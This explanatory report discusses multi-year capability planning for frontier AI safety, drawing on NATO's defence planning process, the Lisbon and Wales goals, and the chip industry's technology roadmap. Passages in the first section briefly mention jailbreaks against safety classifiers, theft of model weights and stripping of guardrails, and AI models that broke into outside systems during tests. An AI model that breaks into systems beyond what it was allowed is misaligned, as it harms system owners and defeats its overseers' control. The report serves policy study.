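# Multi-year plans with measurable capability goals for frontier AI safety

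## What a capability plan is and what it would have to do for AI safety

A capability plan is an agreement, usually covering several years, on what a group needs to be able to do, which member will provide each part, and by when. Alliances plan their defence this way, and some governments prepare for epidemics similarly, because what they need, such as trained crews or vaccine stocks, takes years to build and few members could build all of it alone. The method could also apply to the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, but this is complicated because private companies, known as developers, train those systems.

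Two promises from 2026 show how far a goal in such a plan differs from a pledge. On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, they declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They also promised four layers of checks: internal controls on each model, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The second promise is specific enough that a company would clearly break it by never hiring an outside auditor. But in the text as reported, the signatories set no level that the controls must reach and no deadline for putting any of the checks in place. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements,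 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Anthropic, one of the six companies, had set itself a much narrower goal in February. It uses filters called classifiers to block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and it pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the filters. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants put together. The goal has a party (Anthropic), a measure (a comparison of the jailbreaks found), a level (the participants' combined performance) and a date. In October Anthropic reported that it had succeeded, with its automated system equalling or beating the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight test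 questions and three generations of classifier. Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, which is a real weakness, but the company could have failed, and the goal made clear what would count as failure.

### The planning cycle

In a capability plan, the goals follow from a shared view of the danger and together meet the needs of the whole group, so one developer's goal for itself is not yet a plan. Planners develop such a plan through a planning cycle, which repeats five stages: threat assessment, requirements, goals, delivery and review.

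Suppose that five allied states worry about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. They begin with a threat assessment, a reasoned account of who or what could cause harm, how, and how soon. They might conclude that within two years ordinary criminals will have AI models good enough to shut down a hospital network. Their planners then write a planning scenario, a hypothetical situation used to work out what the group would need, such as three networks going down over one weekend. From the scenario they derive requirements, which are things the group as a whole must be able to do. They set these before deciding who will provide each one. In this example, the group must be able to test every new frontier model for hacking skill before its release and get a hospital running again within two days.

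Next the states divide the requirements among themselves, which planners call apportionment. Each share becomes a capability goal with a named party, a measure, a level and a date. One goal might be that a state's testing body can finish such a test within ten working days by the end of 2028. Delivery is the hiring, buying and building that follows. For AI, the lead time between deciding to build something and being able to use it may be longer than the useful life of the models that prompted the decision. At the review, the states compare what each has delivered with what it promised, then reassess the threat. They can also agree beforehand on signposts, which are observable events that trigger an early revision, such as the first time an AI system attacks a hospital without human help.

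A capability goal can measure inputs, outputs or outcomes. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) notes that members of NATO, whose planning process is the best-known model for capability plans, have until 2035 to spend 3.5 percent of gross domestic product on core defence and 1.5 percent on related security. That target has a party, a measure, a level and a date, but it measures only an input, what members spend. An output measure counts what they can do as a result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* gives an example from October 2026, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. An outcome measure would count the harm avoided, such as break-ins that never happened, which is what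 everyone cares about but nobody can observe directly.

### Safety capabilities

The word "capability" is confusing here because AI researchers use it for what a model can do. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. That skill is a model capability, while the institute's ability to detect it is a safety capability, meaning something a state or developer can do that lowers AI risk. If-then commitments link the two, since a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026), for example, has promised to extend its current protections to more uses of its models if those models could significantly help expert-backed teams make biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than COVID-19.

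Six kinds of safety capability come up repeatedly, and members of a group could in principle share all of them. The most developed is testing models for dangerous skills, as the British institute did with Mythos.

Protecting model weights is another. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds. A thief who copies the files containing them can run the model without the developer watching. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, point out that bad actors already strip the guardrails from models whose weights developers publish, and a thief could do the same to a stolen model. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) treats the problem as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity, which aims to keep data secret, intact and available. Anthropic has listed security improvements for this purpose and aims to complete "a strong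 majority" of them by July 2027.

Detecting misuse means noticing that a customer is using a model to do harm. A single suspicious answer is rarely enough to tell, so investigators look for patterns across many users and conversations. Anthropic wants to have a system by January 2027 that can do this for cyberattacks with little or no human help.

Responding to incidents is at an earlier stage. After models repeatedly broke into outside systems during tests, the British government announced in October that its cyber agency, its AI Security Institute and one of its ministries would develop ways to contain such episodes. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the wider package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The complaint is fair by the standard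 of a capability plan, because the government had only identified a requirement.

Rivals will not take each other's word, so they need a way to verify each other's claims. If a developer promises to run only a model that has passed a test, somebody has to be able to tell whether it has swapped in a different one. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, but the company runs it on its own traffic for its own purposes. A check that satisfies an outsider, let alone a foreign government, is much harder to build.

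Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. One example is building a deliberately misaligned model to see whether the usual tests detect it. Alignment research is probably the worst fit of the six for a plan with dates, because nobody knows how much research a solution would take. A group can promise to run an experiment by a given month, but not that it will produce a particular result.

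### Who holds the knowledge, the computing power and the authority

Developers know most about their own systems and normally decide who else may examine them before release. Computing power is concentrated too. The five largest American cloud companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *UK Collaborates on Global AI Security Efforts* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* puts the share located in Europe at 5 percent. The first figure measures ownership and the second measures location, so they can't be added together.

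National governments have resources that developers lack. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies intelligence and long experience of cybersecurity as things the US government could contribute. Governments also have legal power, and US law matters most for frontier AI. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled access to both, as The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* reported. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. An essay in War on the Rocks called the episode a "pickup game", in which officials and company staff invented the rules as they went along. The government had the legal power to act, but there was no routine for using it and no agreed set of facts.

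AI security institutes (some are or were called AI safety institutes) stand between the two. Zelikow and colleagues want bodies like these to work inside and outside the companies while protecting trade secrets, since "companies should not grade their own homework". In practice the institutes need permission to test models. The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but these did not guarantee access. In September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine describes a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. On either account, the British institute had the staff and methods to test the latest models but could not do so for a few weeks. Access resumed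 by mid-October.

Alliances have the least control over frontier AI development. They can convene their members, write common standards and compare results, but they do not train frontier models and cannot give developers orders. The European Union is a partial exception because it can make laws for companies that sell in its market.

### The pieces that exist

As of early December 2026, no alliance or international body appears to have published a capability plan for frontier AI, though several have produced something that could serve as one stage of the cycle.

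In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a rudimentary shared threat assessment. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) reports that they agreed frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The countries did not say how soon this harm could occur.

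In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) set out something like a list of requirements. In it, 22 leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution that could bring states together once models cross certain thresholds. They left the thresholds to be defined later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories.

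The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to apportioning duties, since its signatories accepted different ones according to their role. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers agreed to admit qualified outside evaluators and to build ways of interrupting their models, while governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and to open safe channels for whistleblowers. Test results that are not sensitive would go into a public repository, which would at least provide some evidence for a review. But the call assigns duties to types of actor, not to particular countries or companies, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. The Dumfries House Principles, which came out of talks convened by King Charles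 and were announced on 4 December, are looser still. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they aim to frame values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

Most capability building happens between institutes. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to develop "shared capabilities", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Britain has since arranged to share research, evaluation methods and staff expertise with Australia. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reports that Britain also renewed a partnership with Canada in October 2026, covering security standards, sensitive reporting and possibly coordinated evaluations. Nine countries and the European Union also belong to a network of institutes founded in November 2024, now called the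 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and coordinated by Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name but mentioned no goal for any member, though the network may well have an unpublished work programme.

The White House's 2025 action plan proposes an "AI global alliance", which MeriTalk's *White House Proposes NATO-Style AI Alliance* compared to NATO. The alliance is mainly about selling American technology to friends and keeping it from adversaries. The Coalition for AI Defense suggested by Zelikow and colleagues comes closer to a planning cycle, since it would assess threats, create countermeasures and pay for preparedness, but it remains a proposal.

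Two other kinds of document resemble capability plans. One is the list of research priorities. The best example is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. Planners could use much of it, especially the work on making risk measurements precise and repeatable, because a level set in a goal means little without such measurements. The list covers what researchers should find out, but not who should do the work or by when, and it deliberately excludes policy research.

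The other is the mission statement. In May 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published three strategic goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support institutions and coordination. These goals explained what the institute was for, but a reviewer could not have shown two years later that it had missed one of them.

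A group could write a proper plan without first agreeing on how the arrival of powerful AI ought to go, because there is probably enough common ground for a first list of requirements. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine views of how it should go and found that better cybersecurity at developers is desirable under almost all of them. Song and colleagues likewise think competitors have reason to share some safety work, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

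It would be hard to get anyone to meet these goals. A British minister cannot make a Californian company hand over a model, and no Western alliance has power over developers in China. The US government does have power over the leading companies, but in September it chose to ask for their signatures. Defence planners work with governments that have joined an alliance and command their own armed forces. It is unclear whether a planning cycle can coordinate parties whom nobody can order to take part.

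## How NATO sets capability goals, and what they have achieved

NATO, a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, has no power to make its members raise taxes, buy weapons or conscript soldiers, as Lapsley and Vandier (2025) point out in *Why NATO’s Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*. Lapsley headed defence planning on NATO's civilian staff, and Vandier commanded the headquarters that works out what forces the alliance needs. Members have nonetheless set each other goals since the early 1950s. They have mostly met these goals when a visible threat or American pressure pushed in the same direction. Otherwise, they have tended to miss or lower them.

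### The five steps

NATO's Defence Planning Process takes four years. It begins with political guidance, which member governments prepare through their Defence Policy and Planning Committee. They base it on the Strategic Concept, NATO's public statement of the dangers it faces and its main tasks. According to NATO's description of the process, the guidance defines the number, scale and nature of the operations that the alliance should be able to conduct, which NATO calls the level of ambition. It also sets priorities and dates. Governments therefore make the political choice of how much protection to aim for before planners work out which forces are needed.

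NATO members can agree on guidance without seeing the same danger. Becker and Bell ran an automated analysis of more than 200 national security strategies and found that the spread in perceived threat grew about sevenfold between 1990 and 2013. It had shrunk by a third by 2019, but the guidance still had to suit countries with views of the threat as different as Portugal's and Estonia's.

In the second step, two military headquarters work out the requirements. Allied Command Transformation, which prepares future forces, leads the work with Allied Command Operations, which would run a war. They use the political guidance and draw on specialists from 14 fields, from air defence to medicine. Every four years they produce a full list, the Minimum Capability Requirements, but they can reopen part of it sooner if circumstances change.

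The third step is apportionment. The two headquarters, again with Transformation in the lead, draft a package of capability goals for each ally, called Capability Targets, with priorities and dates. They follow two principles. "Fair burden-sharing" means that each ally should carry a share in keeping with its resources, and "reasonable challenge" means that a package should stretch an ally without demanding the impossible. Both leave a lot to judgement. NATO's founders had hoped for a formula for how much of the burden each country could bear, but Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, records in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* that this proved impossible. In his time, the staff instead looked for points of special strain in each country's economy and let the other members question its plans.

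The draft packages then go to the allies for consultation, and NATO's civilian International Staff takes over leadership of the process. The allies examine each package together. Defence ministers then adopt the final versions, and in doing so agree to include the goals in their national planning.

The allies are responsible for delivery, the fourth step, but NATO helps throughout the cycle, mostly by getting countries to develop or buy things together. Its staff ask each government what it needs but has not yet ordered, add up the answers and suggest joint purchases. *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (NATO, 2026) says the possible joint orders found in 2025 were worth up to $145 billion, mainly for munitions, drones and air defence.

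The fifth step is a review every two years. Each ally fills in a survey of its forces, plans and budget. The International Staff uses the answers to assess that country, and the military headquarters add a statement of how the country's plans affect the top commander's ability to carry out NATO's missions. The allies examine these assessments together, and then NATO's Military Committee judges the risk from the remaining shortfalls. Finally, ministers endorse a report on the whole alliance. The military judgement makes the review more useful than a tally of goals met and missed, because ministers learn which missed goals would matter in a war.

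### Consensus minus one

NATO normally decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. If that rule applied to the packages, each ally could veto its own. For example, if the draft asked an ally for five brigades, each a few thousand soldiers, and its government wanted to offer three, the government could withhold consent until the number was lowered.

The allies therefore use "consensus minus one" for both the packages and the reviews. An ally can argue against its own package, but it cannot veto what all the others accept. If the other 31 allies insist on five brigades, the package will include five.

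The ally can still build only three brigades, and nobody will punish it. But it will miss a target that every other member thought fair, and two years later reviewers will compare its forces with the target of five. The rule can't force an ally to deliver, but it at least stops the ally from setting its own standard, a protection that Anthropic's jailbreak goal lacked.

The rule overrides only a lone objector, so one sympathetic ally is enough to restore the veto. Governments also have some reason to be lenient with others, because they know their own package will be examined. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often either happens, because the packages are secret.

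### The goals of June 2025

The most recent full set of goals came from a cycle that began in 2023. NATO announced on 5 June 2025 that defence ministers had agreed to them (NATO, 2025). Lapsley and Vandier describe how this cycle differed from earlier ones.

For about thirty years after the Cold War, NATO planners asked allies for heavy forces that could defend NATO territory, while operations far away required lighter ones. National forces came to reflect both demands. In 2022 NATO's leaders made defending their own territory the clear priority, and commanders drew up detailed plans for it. Planners could then base requirements on those plans instead of on a range of imagined wars. They might ask one ally for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, to defend a particular area, and its neighbours for supporting troops or bases.

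NATO used to ask allies mostly for numbers of people or platforms, such as tanks, ships and aircraft. It increasingly asks for an effect, such as the ability to suppress enemy air defences, and lets the ally choose the means. Lapsley and Vandier give the example of an armoured brigade. NATO's template may set numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and reconnaissance units, but an ally that has studied the ground it would fight on may conclude that fewer vehicles and more drones would work better. NATO can accept that answer if Allied Command Transformation can verify it with modelling and simulation.

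That condition is essential because an ally could otherwise call whatever it already owned an equivalent effect. It also lets a goal outlast the equipment planners had in mind when they wrote it. This matters in a war where, according to Lapsley and Vandier, Russia has brought in new capabilities in cycles as short as twelve weeks. A four-year planning cycle is slow by comparison, and it would be slow for AI too.

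The individual packages remain secret, but NATO has published some totals. The goals include a fivefold increase in air and missile defence, thousands more tanks and armoured vehicles, millions more artillery shells, and twice as much logistics, transport and medical support. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), by the Polish government-funded research centre OSW, cites press leaks that NATO needs 49 more brigades. OSW also reports that European allies and Canada should provide 70 percent of the alliance's military capabilities, up from 56 percent, while the American share falls to 30 percent.

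The goals then led to the 2035 spending target. At a press conference, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance's earlier target of 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) had been "plucked from the air", whereas the new target of 3.5 percent for core defence was an estimate of what the June goals would cost (NATO, 2025). He called the additional 1.5 percent for related needs, such as bridges that can carry tanks, "a bit of a guesstimate". The two figures add up to the 5 percent that President Trump had demanded. When a journalist suggested that the total had been worked backwards from that demand, Rutte defended both parts on military grounds.

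Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, did not accept the figure and said that Spain could meet its NATO commitments by spending 2.1 percent of GDP. He had a point under the logic of the process, because allies receive different packages and pay different prices for soldiers and equipment, so there is no obvious reason why they should all need to spend the same share of GDP. Rutte insisted that every ally needed to spend 3.5 percent. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot see Spain's package or its cost.

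### The Lisbon goals of 1952

NATO first made a serious attempt to set measurable goals after the Korean War broke out in 1950 and made a Soviet attack on Western Europe seem much more likely. Military staff estimated that the alliance needed about 90 divisions, the large army formations that planners mainly used to count forces. European governments feared that rearming so fast would wreck their economic recovery, so NATO asked three senior figures, Averell Harriman of the United States, Jean Monnet of France and Edwin Plowden of Britain, to fit the military demands to what members could afford.

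At Lisbon in February 1952, ministers adopted force goals for the end of 1952, 1953 and 1954. Kugler (1990), in *Laying the Foundations*, a history written for the research organisation RAND, gives these as 50, 75 and 96 divisions. Duffield, in *Lisbon Agreement on NATO Force Levels*, puts the 1954 goal at 90 divisions, with 42 ready to fight and 48 that could mobilise within thirty days.

Allies came close to the goal in the first year. By Duffield's count, they had all 25 ready divisions they had promised, and 20 of nearly 29 reserve divisions. But Ismay admitted that some were less ready than planned, with "serious deficiencies in support units, equipment and supplies". He also warned against counting divisions at all, since a division could have anywhere from 10,000 to 25,000 men. The goal was set in divisions, which were easy to count, and governments raised fighting units faster than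 the supply services those units needed.

In April 1953 ministers cut the goal for the end of that year from about 72 divisions to 57. Duffield blames overly optimistic economic assumptions. Kugler calculates that even if every member had kept its promises, they would have supplied only 37 to 42 of the 54 divisions required in Central Europe. The plan counted on another 12 from West Germany, which was not a member and had no army. The allies took more than two years to agree to let it rearm, and by 1959 it had deployed four divisions. France had promised about 15, but 10 of those were in Indochina and elsewhere. A plan for frontier AI could easily repeat the mistake NATO made with West Germany by giving a goal to a developer that has never agreed to take part.

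Whether the allies ever reached the 1954 level depends on which divisions are counted. In 1954, Ismay credited NATO with some 100 divisions, active and reserve, "in varying states of combat readiness". By that count, NATO had passed the Lisbon goal. Time magazine, reporting while West German rearmament was still under debate, counted only about 50 divisions that were on duty or could mobilise within thirty days. It also said that NATO had met about 95 percent of that year's commitments, but only after trimming its objectives several times.

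According to Time, the trimming was more than an excuse, because NATO's military thinking had changed. Nuclear weapons looked like a cheaper way to deter an attack, and in 1957 the alliance adopted a strategy that relied on using them early. Its commanders then wanted 30 divisions in Central Europe. Kugler finds that several members took the chance to cut their forces below even the new, lower goals, and in 1959 the alliance had 19 divisions in place there, not counting reinforcements. Planners can have good reasons to revise a goal, but they should keep the original on record so that a reviewer can tell a change of strategy from a failure to deliver.

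Kugler estimates that NATO's conventional strength roughly quadrupled during the 1950s, but it is hard to credit the Lisbon goals with this growth. According to Ismay, the alliance had about 12 divisions in December 1949 and 35 in December 1951, so much of the increase came before ministers adopted the goals. Greece and Turkey then added their armies when they joined in 1952. Kugler concludes more broadly that the alliance performed best under an intense sense of threat and slackened when tension eased.

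The more lasting product of Lisbon was the Annual Review, the predecessor of today's process. Ismay describes how 14 governments answered the same questionnaire and then read each other's replies. The questionnaire came with about 200 pages of instructions to make the answers comparable. Governments also began to treat goals differently by year, with "firm" goals for the coming year, "provisional" goals for the year after and "planning" goals for the third. Each review made the previous year's provisional goals firm, with changes based on experience. This let governments plan ahead without promising money that their parliaments had not yet approved.

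### The Wales pledge of 2014

Six decades later, NATO's leaders tried a much simpler goal when they met in Wales in September 2014, a few months after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. Carnegie Endowment (2015) singles out two parts of their response as especially significant: a plan to have forces ready to move more quickly, and a spending pledge. Members that spent less than 2 percent of GDP on defence would "aim to move towards" that level within ten years. They would also aim to put 20 percent of their defence budgets into major equipment.

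The wording was loose enough that an ally could miss 2 percent and still claim to have kept its word. But the pledge was more concrete than NATO's 1978 goal, which Becker and Bell describe as an annual increase of around 3 percent with nothing about what to buy. Douglas Lute, a former US ambassador to NATO, told FPRI (2024), an American research institute, that it was also the first pledge on defence spending made by heads of state and government. He said they also agreed some output measures, which got less attention. Denmark has published a list of such measures, which includes the share of its soldiers, aircraft and ships that it can deploy, and the share that it can keep deployed.

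Defence ministers had already endorsed both spending targets, including the 2 percent figure, in 2006, but most allies then ignored them, according to Friends of Europe's *Why NATO's defence pledge matters*. Between 2004 and 2014, military spending as a share of GDP fell by 10 percent in Germany, 13 percent in Britain and 41 percent in Latvia. When leaders made the pledge, 25 of the 28 allies were below 2 percent, according to Defence in Depth's *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing* (2017).

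Eleven allies met the guideline in 2023, and 23 met it in 2024. NATO estimates that every ally except Iceland, which has no armed forces, met it in 2025. Spending by European allies and Canada rose by 106 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2025. It grew by about 20 percent in each of 2024 and 2025, and those two years account for roughly three-fifths of the increase. A small part of the rise came from adding Finland to the total when it joined in 2023 and Sweden when it joined in 2024.

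Rutte called this late surge a "hockey stick", after the shape it makes on a graph, and tried to prevent another. Under the 2025 agreement, each ally must submit annual plans showing a credible path to 5 percent by 2035, and the alliance will review progress in 2029. OSW reports that the Baltic states wanted a 2030 deadline and Rutte first proposed 2032, but most allies preferred 2035, well after the terms of their parliaments at the time would end.

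### How much of the rise the pledge explains

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Donald Trump, who had threatened allies over their spending in his first term, returned to office in January 2025. Either event could explain much of the surge without any pledge. Combined spending by European allies and Canada has risen every year since 2014, so Rutte oversimplifies when he gives Trump most of the credit, saying that at first "nothing happened" and that countries began to spend much more after Trump became president in 2017. Still, the timing of the surge suggests that the deadline alone did not produce it.

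In *Pledge and Forget?* (2024), Jordan Becker, an American army officer and scholar who has advised the US mission to NATO, examined how NATO and EU members divided their defence budgets. To try to isolate the effect of the pledge, Becker also compared Denmark and Norway, which had made it, with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in spending instead of levels. For example, if spending had grown by 30 percent in the first pair after 2014 and by 10 percent in the second, a researcher would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the pledge, assuming that spending in all four countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Becker concluded that the pledge had led allies to spend more, particularly on new equipment, although nobody could enforce it.

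The four countries are well chosen because all are Nordic democracies close to Russia. A general fear of Russia should have raised spending in both pairs, so comparing them removes much of its effect. But Washington directed its complaints at allies, so Denmark and Norway felt both the pledge and American pressure, while Finland and Sweden were largely spared both. The comparison therefore can't separate the two effects, a difficulty Becker had warned about in 2017. Four countries are also a very small sample, and one country's purchase of fighter jets could change the result.

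In *Setting targets*, Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025) asked why states had agreed to the pledge and why most had complied. They borrowed an idea from research on environmental treaties, where a country's willingness to cut pollution depends on how much the pollution harms it and how much the cuts would cost. For NATO, the equivalents are how exposed a country is to attack and how expensive it would be to reach the target. The researchers built a dataset of these factors and interviewed participants in the negotiations. They combined regression with coincidence analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome (University of Bergen, *CNA applied in Peace Research*).

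Both exposure and cost affected the order in which states agreed to the pledge and how far they later complied with it. This fits what has happened since. Poland and Lithuania were on course to pass 3.5 percent in 2025, ten years early, while Spain, at the far end of the continent, rejected the new target. If the pledge had been the main cause of higher spending, a country's distance from Russia should have mattered less. The pledge could still have had some effect, because the findings explain why some states complied more than others, and a common target could have raised spending everywhere.

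The 2 percent target set in 2006 had no visible effect while Russia seemed harmless and Washington's complaints were mild, which is probably the best evidence of what the number achieves by itself. After 2014 the danger was real, leaders had personally endorsed the figure, and NATO published each country's result every year. The pledge gave American presidents a simple standard to hold allies to and defence ministers an argument to use against their finance ministries. That probably made the increase larger and more even than it would have been, but most of it seems to have been due to the Russian threat and American pressure.

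### From money to forces

More spending is useful only if it turns into forces. Becker (2017), in *Clearing the Air on Transatlantic Burden-Sharing, Part III*, used data from 2006 to 2014 to compare European countries' defence spending in one year with the shares of their forces that they could deploy and sustain on operations three years later. Countries that spent more of their GDP on defence, or more of their defence budget on equipment, could later deploy and sustain larger shares of their forces.

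How much higher is unclear. Becker writes that one extra percentage point of GDP went with 0.19 points more deployable forces and 0.59 points more sustainable forces. If so, the return was tiny, since an ally that doubled its spending from 1 to 2 percent of GDP would raise the deployable share of its forces by only about 0.2 percentage points. But his table presents the same figures as correlations, which measure how closely two things move together, not how much one changes with the other. His graphs show that past spending accounted for just 6 percent of the variation in deployable forces, while past equipment spending accounted for 38 percent of the variation in sustainable ones. What a country buys therefore seems to matter a good deal, which supports the 20 percent equipment target. The analysis does not adjust for other differences between countries, such as wealth or perceived threats.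 It also ends in the year of the pledge, so it cannot show whether money spent because of the pledge was spent well.

There is some evidence that allied navies shrank after the pledge, at least for the alliance as a whole. Researchers used *Jane's Fighting Ships* to add up the naval tonnage of 22 allies, excluding the United States, for each year from 2009 to 2019. After adjusting for factors such as national wealth, trade and the size of the Russian fleet, they found that total tonnage was about 18 percent lower in the years after the pledge, or some 35,000 tons per country. Tonnage relative to GDP also fell, by 0.03 to 0.04 on an index that averaged 0.23. NATO members' total tonnage fell relative to that of countries outside the alliance as well.

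Their explanation is that allies under pressure to spend more saved on whatever they expected the United States to provide anyway. American warships protect the main sea routes for America's own reasons, so a European government could neglect its fleet with little fear of losing that protection.

The fleets did shrink, but the cause is less certain. The researchers inferred the shift in spending from tonnage, not budgets. Tonnage is also a poor measure of quality, and a single vessel can distort it. One supply ship enlarged Norway's navy by about 40 percent in 2019. European fleets had been shrinking well before the 2014 pledge, and because warships take years to build, some of the later decline must reflect earlier government decisions. The seizure of Crimea, also in 2014, gave governments another reason to favour armies over navies. The data also stop before the large budget increases of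 the 2020s. Even so, any plan that sets a spending goal, including one for AI safety, plausibly carries the risk that members will meet the total while cutting the parts they expect others to cover.

Allies have a weaker record on the capability goals than on the 2 percent pledge. According to OSW, Allied Command Transformation reported that NATO entered the 2025 round with a 30 percent capability gap because allies had not met some of the goals from earlier cycles. Rutte also spoke of "many, many gaps" left over from the last round. The public could follow spending as a share of GDP but could not see which forces were missing. It is difficult to say much more because the goals are secret and, as of 2017, only Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had chosen to publish their output measures.

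Some of the gap should close without further promises, because more of the equipment that allies ordered in 2024 and 2025 should be in service by the 2029 review. If the gap is still near 30 percent then, after the fastest rise in European defence spending for decades, a shortage of money will no longer be enough to explain it.

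## Plans that depended on private companies: chips, vaccines and encryption

Unlike NATO's plans, a plan for frontier AI would need private companies to meet some of its goals. Three earlier plans also depended on companies: one to keep shrinking computer chips, one to speed up vaccines, tests and treatments for new diseases, and one to replace encryption that future computers could break. Companies did most when a goal matched something they hoped to sell or needed to protect, and least when their main customer was a government that might lose interest.

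### Chips

In 1987 planners from rival American chipmakers began meeting to work out how their industry could be competitive by the early 1990s. Their companies were forming SEMATECH, a research consortium with the US government. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the effort from inside SEMATECH. One early goal was to make chips with features 0.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide by 1993. SEMATECH demonstrated the technology by the end of that year.

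The chip industry was less enthusiastic about a goal that came from Washington. In 1991 a national advisory committee and the White House science office held a workshop on whether American companies could make a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Many in the industry thought they could, but were less sure that going faster would pay. A year later the industry drew up its own roadmap, which gave 2004 as the date for the same chip.

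That document became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, led the work, and in November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government spent three days on it in Texas. The organisers had already outlined what each generation of chips should look like, at three-year intervals up to 2007, including a reduction in feature size from 0.5 micrometres to 0.10. Eleven working groups each drafted what one technology would have to achieve by each date. The lithography group, which dealt with printing patterns onto silicon, had to check its draft with the wiring and materials groups, because finer patterns are useful only if the chip can still be wired. The groups alternated between joint and separate sessions until they agreed or took their dispute to an open debate.

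The groups also worked to a budget. Processing a square centimetre of silicon cost $4.00 in 1992 and was supposed to cost $3.50 by 2007, and lithography could account for 35 percent of the total. The roadmap thus divided requirements among technologies and never among companies, and each goal had a measure, a level and a date but no named party responsible for meeting it.

SEMATECH adopted the chip industry's roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which chip research to fund. When the 1992 roadmap exercise found that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board started work on all three in 1993.

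From 1998, industry groups in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. The tables in an early edition used red for any goal where "Manufacturable solutions are not known", and most of the goals marked red were due within five years. Engineers came to call these red areas "red brick walls". Researchers could see from the marking where a breakthrough would find customers. It also separated goals that needed only money and effort from goals that might prove impossible. A plan for AI safety would need to make the same distinction for alignment research.

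Rival chipmakers had good reasons to take part. The roadmap cost about $1 million a year, a trivial amount for an industry expecting sales of more than $135 billion in 1995. It also avoided the areas in which they competed. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) carried a notice that it was for technology assessment only, without regard to commercial considerations about individual products.

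Most of all, chipmakers depended on the same suppliers, who needed years to develop a new machine and so had to know in advance what their customers would want. In 1992 the roadmap still allowed for wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, anywhere from 200 to 400 millimetres across. By 1994 the industry had settled on 300 millimetres for the chip generations due in 2001 and 2004, so nobody could have used a machine built for 400.

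Paolo Gargini, who led the international roadmap, credits it with removing several "red brick walls", or technical problems with no known solution. He says the 1998 edition prompted researchers and manufacturers to develop a completely new transistor structure and to replace the aluminium wiring inside chips. He may well be right, but he is not a neutral judge, and component costs had already been falling by about 30 percent a year for nearly three decades when Spencer and Seidel wrote. The 1994 edition assumed that this progress would continue because its organisers could not agree on how to predict a slowdown. The roadmap probably helped companies keep up a pace that the market already rewarded.

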